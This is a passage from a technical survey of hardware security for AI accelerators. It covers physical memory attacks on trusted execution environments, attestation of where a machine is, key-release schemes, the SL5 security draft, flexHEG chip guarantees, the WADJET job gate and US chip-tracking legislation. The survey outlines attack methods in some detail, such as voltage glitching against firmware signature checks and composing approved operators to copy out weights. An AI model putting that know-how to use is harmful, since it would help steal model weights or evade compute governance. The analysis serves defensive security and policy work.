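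Sardar and colleagues compare their flaw's severity score of 7.5 with Fabricked's 5.9, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. However, the scores are a poor guide to overall danger because TEE.fail and WireTap have none. Intel and AMD do not count these two attacks as vulnerabilities in their products.

### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD says that Battering RAM and TEE.fail both fall outside the published threat model for SEV-SNP, so it plans no mitigation for either. It took this position on Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and later on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

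Intel's reason is more technical. In 2021 it wrote that this type of memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the newer attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but leaves the exclusion unchanged.

The main practical defence of this position is that large cloud providers guard their buildings. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. Attaching a probe to a live server there would probably involve several people, any of whom might report it. Secret legal orders are a quieter threat, according to the post, because a government could obtain data through the provider's lawyers without sending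 anyone to the building.

Critics answer that customers buy the technology so that they don't have to trust the provider. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chuang and colleagues make a similar point about blockchain networks, many of which admit any machine with a valid attestation report, wherever it is, so the operator may be a stranger with a server at home.

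Each side is right for some customers. Guards make these attacks much harder for outsiders and most employees, which may be enough for someone renting from a large cloud. But the guards work for the server's owner, so they don't protect a customer whose adversary is the owner. The vendors state in their own documents that memory encryption doesn't protect that customer either.

### Proving where a machine is

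A customer who trusts a provider's data centre still needs to know that the machine is inside it. In *Proof of Cloud* (2025), Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues point out that standard attestation doesn't show where the processor is. For example, the Ritual employee notes that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs, so anyone can run it on their own TDX server and produce a report that would look like one from Google's data centre.

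Several schemes try to supply the missing evidence:

- *Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements* let an owner sign a statement containing a machine's unique identifier. The customer compares it with the identifier in Intel's certificate.
- *AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key* lets a cloud provider's machines sign reports with a key that AMD has linked to that provider.
- *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai's proposal, uses an organisation's signed list of chips and works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It added about 5 milliseconds to attestation on Intel machines.
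- *Data Center Execution Assurance*, from Rezabek and colleagues, links the confidential VM to a separate security chip or a virtual version of one. Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds.
- *The Proof of Cloud Alliance* keeps a shared register of machines whose location its members have verified, for example by visiting. Adding a machine requires a majority vote.

A provider's signed list of chips can help even after an attacker steals an Intel key. Intel's certificate ties the key to the machine it came from, so a forged report would carry the identifier of the attacker's machine, which is not on the list.

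But the list shows only who is responsible for the machine, not whether anyone has attached a probe to it. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines and leaves physical security to the organisation. These schemes therefore protect a customer who trusts the provider from impostors, but they don't protect against the provider itself. They also identify the machine that contains the CPU, so they offer no direct evidence of where the GPU is.

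### The accelerator's own memory

None of the four attacks involved trying to read a GPU's memory. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked next to the processor inside the same package. Two papers describe its protection differently. *C8s* (2026), a design for protected cloud software, describes NVIDIA's confidential mode as extending memory encryption to the GPU. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on private language model services, refers only to "isolated device memory".

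The second description fits NVIDIA's account of the H100 better, because data on the GPU stays in plaintext and NVIDIA relies on the package to keep out common attack tools.

The argument is plausible because HBM has no socket where an attacker could fit a device like those used on server memory. The attacker would have to open the package while keeping the chip working, which would be closer to the invasive laboratory work that even the Confidential Computing Consortium leaves out of scope.

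However, this argument rests on how the chip is built, and it has far less experimental evidence behind it than the attacks on CPU memory do. TEE.fail also greatly reduced the cost of a probe for CPU memory, which is another reason for caution. HBM is much harder to tap, but anyone who managed it would find the data unencrypted.

Among later chips, the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its memory, which is outside the package. Asad and Grunseid describe the B200's PCIe and NVLink connections as encrypted, but describe the data in its memory, which is HBM, only as "protected". VentureBeat reports that the Rubin system encrypts every bus, but does not make clear whether this includes the connections inside each GPU package.

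Even when a chip encrypts its memory, a probe could reveal patterns if the encryption were deterministic, as it is on current server CPUs.

An owner who wants a model's weights or a customer's prompts would probably first attack the confidential VM or, on eight-GPU Hopper servers, the unencrypted NVLink connections outside the package.

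## Proposals and standards for policy the host cannot override

Closing an accelerator's memory to the host keeps weights and prompts secret, but it does not limit what the accelerator computes. A company training a forbidden model on its own H100s can turn on confidential mode to keep the training private. Policy the host cannot override could limit the computation itself by restricting which code may run, where data may go or how many chips may work together.

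Hiding data from the host and restricting what the accelerator runs are separate protections, and a chip can have one without the other. NVIDIA's confidential mode hides data but lets the customer run any program. WADJET, a hardware gate from November 2026, approves each job an accelerator runs but does not hide the data. The difference matters most when the server's owner also owns the model, because there is then no secret to keep from the host, and the policy has to bind someone who controls all the software and can open the case.

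### Silicon, signed firmware and withheld keys

The most rigid way to enforce a rule is to build it into the chip. A manufacturer can blow a fuse that disables a debugging port, or leave out the circuit that would let a host read certain memory. No software can reverse these choices and nobody can correct a mistake in them, so this method suits simple rules that should never change.

Signed firmware is more flexible. The chip's secure boot runs only code that the manufacturer has signed, so the host cannot install a version that lacks the rule. The chip also needs rollback protection, which rejects any firmware with a version number lower than the one stored in the chip's secure memory. Otherwise, the host could reinstall an old signed version with a known flaw.

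*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a rule enforced by firmware, which stops the accelerator unless it regularly receives a new licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. It also describes the usual physical attack on firmware rules, in which the attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage while the boot code checks the signature, so that a bad signature passes. Designers can make this attack harder by repeating the check.

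The third way keeps the means of enforcement off the machine. The model's owner encrypts the weights and stores the key on a separate server, which releases it only after attestation shows that the accelerator has the right settings. The host can still change those settings, but the server then does not release the key.

### What happens when the host switches isolation off

Suppose a developer stores encrypted weights on a rented server with one H100 and runs the key server in its own building. The key server's policy requires confidential mode, firmware with the latest fixes, and a confidential VM running the developer's approved program.

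1. The VM asks for the key. The key server sends a fresh random number and receives signed reports from the CPU and GPU. Both match the policy, so it encrypts the key for that VM alone, and the model starts.
2. The server's operator decides to take the weights and switches confidential mode off. The change has no effect until a reset, which erases the GPU's memory.
3. The GPU restarts without protection. The operator can now read all its memory through the BARs, but the weights are gone. The disk still holds the encrypted file.
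4. The operator restarts the service, and the VM asks for the key again. The GPU's new report shows that confidential mode is off. The operator can neither alter this report nor reuse an old one.
5. The key server refuses, and the weights stay encrypted.

The operator could still change the mode, but the key server made the change useless for stealing this model. The method depends on the reset erasing memory. Otherwise, a chip could pass the check, and the host could drop its protection and expose the weights a second later.

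In normal mode, the operator can still use the GPU to run any other model, or train a new one, without a key from the key server. Key release can therefore ensure that a particular model runs only on protected chips, but not that a particular chip runs only approved models. Similarly, a key server can cap how many chips run the developer's model, for example by withholding the key from a ninth GPU when the policy allows eight, but it cannot cap how many chips the operator uses to train its own model.

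The key server also cannot take back a key it has released. If the developer wants the model to stop after a day, the approved program has to stop itself and request the key again, using a clock that the host cannot turn back. If an attacker can forge or relay attestation, the key server will release the key because every check will appear to pass.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most explicit demand for accelerators with rules the host cannot override. Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights, means security that could plausibly withstand the world's most capable state attackers. The standard describes such an attack as an operation with about 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers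 from AI labs, published version 0.1 in March 2026 as a preliminary draft.

The draft adds AI-specific requirements to a US government catalogue of security controls. The most relevant control, SC-49, makes the accelerator and the host separate security domains. The accelerator must block the host from memory that holds sensitive data and must control that setting itself. According to the guidance, "The host cannot override these policies even with privileged access."

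Several other controls support this one:

- *Attestation (IA-3):* An accelerator proves its identity and firmware to remote parties. Accelerators also authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the host.
- *Key storage (SC-28(3)):* Keys stay in a dedicated secure element that the host cannot read.
- *Firmware (SI-7(10)):* The accelerator rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even from a host with full access.
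- *Programs (SI-7(15)):* The accelerator checks a signature on all the code it runs, including the small operators that make up a model.
- *Data paths (SC-8(1)):* Hardware encrypts the links between chips. The accelerator must shut the host out of memory before decrypting incoming data, and must finish encrypting the results before letting the host back in.
- *Tampering (SR-9):* Physical protection covers every place where data is in plaintext, including the compute cores.

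SI-7(15) covers behaviour as well as secrecy, and it is the hardest of these to satisfy. Even if every operator is signed, a hostile host could combine approved operators to copy weights into an answer. GuardAIn's sequence check addresses this danger, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. They suggest two defences. Firmware can check the whole sequence of tasks, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 design by Dhar and colleagues for Huawei's chips. Alternatively, developers can fuse many operators into a few large programs, which leaves the host fewer pieces to rearrange.

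The standard also puts one rule outside the accelerator. Systems that can read the most sensitive weights sit in a "Weight Enclave", and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. The draft does not set a rate, but at 100 kilobytes per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 116 days. The limit would still work if every accelerator inside were compromised. The limit depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs people need, so it suits internal research better than a service with millions of users.

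#### Gaps and timetable

Thiergart and colleagues find three gaps in current products. NVIDIA Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected CPU, commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and nothing on the market prevents composition attacks.

The first criticism needs qualifying, because the H100's own firmware sets up its firewalls. But the GPU still executes commands from the confidential VM, which only the CPU protects. In that sense the accelerator is not yet an independent domain, and SC-49 requires more than NVIDIA has documented.

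The task force wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Buyers have to request the hardware features while the chip is still being designed. Before accepting delivery, they should test a sample to check that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time and whether checks on sequences of operators are practical for training and research.

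### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

SL5 protects a lab's models from outsiders. Other researchers want chips that can hold the lab itself, or a whole country, to an agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to AI chips, a combination it calls flexHEG. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the work.

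The *guarantee processor* is a small, general-purpose processor between the AI chip and the outside world. It observes the data and instructions that pass in and out, and it can sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP" (a count of arithmetic operations) without revealing the model. It can also enforce rules by preventing the chip from working, and firmware updates can change those rules.

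The *secure enclosure* surrounds both chips. Its sensors detect intrusion, for example by measuring the electrical properties of a fine conductor embedded in the walls. If someone cuts the conductor, the enclosure erases the secret keys. It can also destroy the AI chip by discharging capacitors into it or permanently closing thousands of tiny switches inside it. Rules about future use require destroying the chip, because an owner who only wanted to escape the rules would not mind losing the keys.

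#### Limiting how many chips work together

A rule on cluster size shows how the parts would work together. Suppose an agreement lets chips A and B train together but not chip C. Each guarantee processor reads a declared map of which chips will communicate, then gets the public keys of its approved partners from a regulator or a local table. A's guarantee processor creates a session key, encrypts it so that only B can decrypt it, and uses it to encrypt everything A sends. If the owner runs a cable to C, C cannot decrypt the data it receives.

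Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all of its memory traffic would take about 11%. Dedicated encryption hardware could reduce this overhead.

The guarantee processor has to sit on the links it is meant to control. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, because a third party could do it without redesigning the GPU. But a network card handles traffic between servers, not the NVLink traffic inside them. It could limit how many servers or racks train together, whereas a limit on individual GPUs would need something closer to the chip.

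#### Four places to put it

| Location of the rule | What it could do | Main weakness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a CPU's TEE | Produce a signed record of what ran | The owner can run other software instead | Near term |
| Accelerator firmware | Stop the chip without a valid licence | Needs the manufacturer's help; voltage attacks | Near term |
| Added hardware, such as a new network card | Monitor or block traffic | Easier to detach from the accelerator | Sooner than a new chip |
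| Custom hardware in the accelerator | See and control the most | Cannot protect chips already sold | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

The last figure is the sum of two estimates by Petrie and Aarne: one to four years to add the changes to all leading chip designs, and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to become useless for frontier development. The period starts when the manufacturer begins active work. If that happened in January 2027, the new chips would take over between late 2030 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, which is no longer possible with custom hardware.

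NVIDIA lets an added device read the GPU's memory through DMA in normal mode but blocks this in confidential mode. Isolation that keeps out a hostile host also keeps out a device meant to check the workload, unless the manufacturer makes an exception, which would create a new path into the protected region.

#### How strong the enclosure would be

Secure enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. In their report, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices then on sale with the highest US government rating for physical security, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. But they judge that state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they could not estimate the cost per device. An AI chip is harder to seal because it may give off 1,200 watts of heat, which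 air or liquid must carry away.

How strong the tamper protection must be depends on the rule. Verifying a treaty may only require that nobody can tamper with thousands of chips unnoticed, and seals and cameras could help with that soon. A rule that must stop a single determined owner needs an enclosure that reacts before the owner gets through it.

Most of flexHEG has not been built. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that measures a chip's power use, which can suggest what kind of work the chip is doing but cannot block that work. There are also some rules that no chip could enforce. Petrie and colleagues point out that a model searching for security holes performs the same computation whether its user plans to repair them or exploit them.

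### A network processor outside the host's control

Some of the hardware for enforcing rules outside the host is already on sale. NVIDIA's BlueField is a network card with its own processor cores, memory and operating system. NVIDIA says an administrator can put the card in a restricted mode in which the host sends traffic through it but cannot reconfigure it. An intruder who took over the server's operating system would then still be bound by the card's rules. Amazon's Nitro cards work on the same principle.

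Such a card can readily restrict where data goes. It could allow connections only to approved addresses, or cap the outgoing data rate as the SL5 draft proposes. But it is poorly placed to control which code runs, because the GPU receives its programs from the host over PCIe. If the VM encrypts its traffic, the card can read only the destination and volume.

The restricted mode also does little to address an owner with physical access, who could replace the card or add another. A key server could counter this by requiring attestation from both the card and the GPU, but that would again protect only the data the key unlocks. NVIDIA's description is a vendor's account of intended behaviour, which is weaker evidence than an attack test on a working server.

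### WADJET: one approval for one whole job

Controlling which work may start requires a check between the host and the accelerator's control registers. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built such a check on a Zynq-7020, a small chip that combines an ordinary processor with an FPGA. To start a job on the chip's matrix-multiplication accelerator, software normally writes 12 values to the accelerator's registers, covering the addresses of the inputs, weights and output, the matrix sizes and some settings. The last write sets a start bit.

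Checking each write separately leaves a loophole. Suppose an authority has approved one job that reads a small matrix and another that reads a large one. A hostile program could send the first job's addresses followed by the second job's sizes. Every write is genuine, but together they make the accelerator read past the end of the small matrix. In a software model, El-Hadedy mixed pairs of approved jobs in 11,000 ways. With a separate authentication tag on each write, 8,000 of the mixtures started a job that nobody had approved. The other 3,000 happened to match an approved job.

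WADJET approves the 12 writes as a unit:

1. An authority on a separate board builds the job, gives it a sequence number, and encrypts and authenticates it with a key that the host's software does not have.
2. The software passes the sealed job to the gate. It has no other path to the accelerator's registers.
3. The gate decrypts the job into a quarantine buffer and checks its authentication tag. It then checks that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted before.
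4. The gate records the number as used, and only then writes the 12 values itself, ending with the start bit.

If a check fails, none of the writes reaches the accelerator. El-Hadedy ran a small language model 100 times, which required 21,000 jobs, and the gate released them all. It released none of 12,600 altered jobs and none of 2,100 repeated ones. El-Hadedy also proved, for every possible sequence of inputs, that the gate's logic never releases a job without a valid tag and a new number. The proof treats the cipher as a separate component, which El-Hadedy checked against official test values. To test whether the proof would catch errors, El-Hadedy introduced 12 faults into the design, and the proof failed each time.

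Starting a sealed job took about 13 microseconds, compared with 3 for a direct start. This added roughly 0.5 to 1.4% to a job's running time, not counting the time the authority needs to seal and deliver the job.

The guarantee is narrow. The gate fixes the address of the weights but not what is stored there, so the host could load a different model and have the approved jobs run it. The host can also skip a job and submit the next one. If the skipped job applied a safety filter, this might defeat the policy even though every job that ran was approved. GuardAIn protects better against skipped jobs because it checks the whole task list.

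WADJET's security also depends on whoever controls the FPGA's reset, clock and configuration. Resetting the gate clears its key and its record of used jobs, so a host that could reset it and load its own key could approve its own work. Trusted boot software has to guard those controls, but El-Hadedy's prototype did not include that software. The tests excluded physical attacks.

A larger gate would not be enough to extend the idea to a data-centre GPU. A GPU fetches long streams of commands from memory, and some of its work depends on earlier results, so an authority could not easily list every job in advance. WADJET's advantage over the external security controllers in earlier research is that it needs no protected CPU. It shows that simple hardware can enforce a rule even against privileged software, at least for an accelerator whose jobs fit in 96 bytes.

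### Who gets the power the host loses

All of these schemes move authority from the host's owner to someone else, which with signed firmware is whoever holds the signing key. The SL5 draft requires accelerators to accept only the manufacturer's firmware. This stops the host from installing its own, but the manufacturer can still change every protection on the chip. A government could order it to do so, or a thief could steal the key. Attestation would show that the firmware had changed, but most customers check the attestation report against a list of good versions that the manufacturer also supplies.

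NVIDIA has publicly opposed rules that outsiders could impose on its customers' chips. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and he distinguished it from optional software that the user controls.

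This is a strong objection to a secret mechanism with one master key. It applies less to key release, where the party in charge can withhold only its own data and the chip keeps working for everyone else. NVIDIA's confidential mode already supports key release. Licensing firmware is much closer to what Reber opposes, since a regulator could disable a chip by not renewing its licence.

FlexHEG's designers accept that a global system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". As one safeguard, they propose making the guarantee processor open source, so that rival states can inspect the design for backdoors and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest running the same instructions on guarantee processors from several manufacturers and comparing the results, although they note that one compromised processor might then sabotage the chip.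 They keep the tamper response physically separate from the guarantee processor to rule out a remote self-destruct command.

The designers consider shared signing the most important safeguard. The right to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. For an international agreement, they suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, so that no single state could easily use the rules for its own ends. But the proposal also allows for compulsory updates, perhaps every three months, with the guarantee processor blocking any chip that misses one. Together, these features could create a new kind of kill switch. If five states share control and any four can sign an update, two states can block all updates by refusing to sign, and every chip stops three months later. Lowering the threshold to three would make a shutdown harder but a hostile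 rule easier to pass.

A safer default would be for chips to continue under the old rules when the signers disagree, although this would leave known security flaws unpatched. Petrie and colleagues also describe a version that only verifies claims and enforces nothing. They argue that it would give states no coercive power they do not already have. It would also avoid most of the dispute, but violations would have to be punished afterwards by other means.

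Even with open designs and shared signing, a country that can make its own advanced chips could leave the agreement by producing some without guarantee processors.

### US legislation in December 2026

The US Congress is considering a much more limited rule about where chips are. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act among the bills whose language the defence bill includes. As of 9 December, the defence bill was not law.

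The Chip Security Act does not necessarily require any rule inside the chip. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections of the buyer's site would count. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a mechanism for exported chips. Rehman objects that a smuggler could prepare for inspections held at regular intervals.

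The industry's position on feasibility is unclear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, said NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. It offers Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Because the customer controls the tool, it is compatible with Reber's position, but a customer who meant to smuggle chips would have a strong reason to leave it off.
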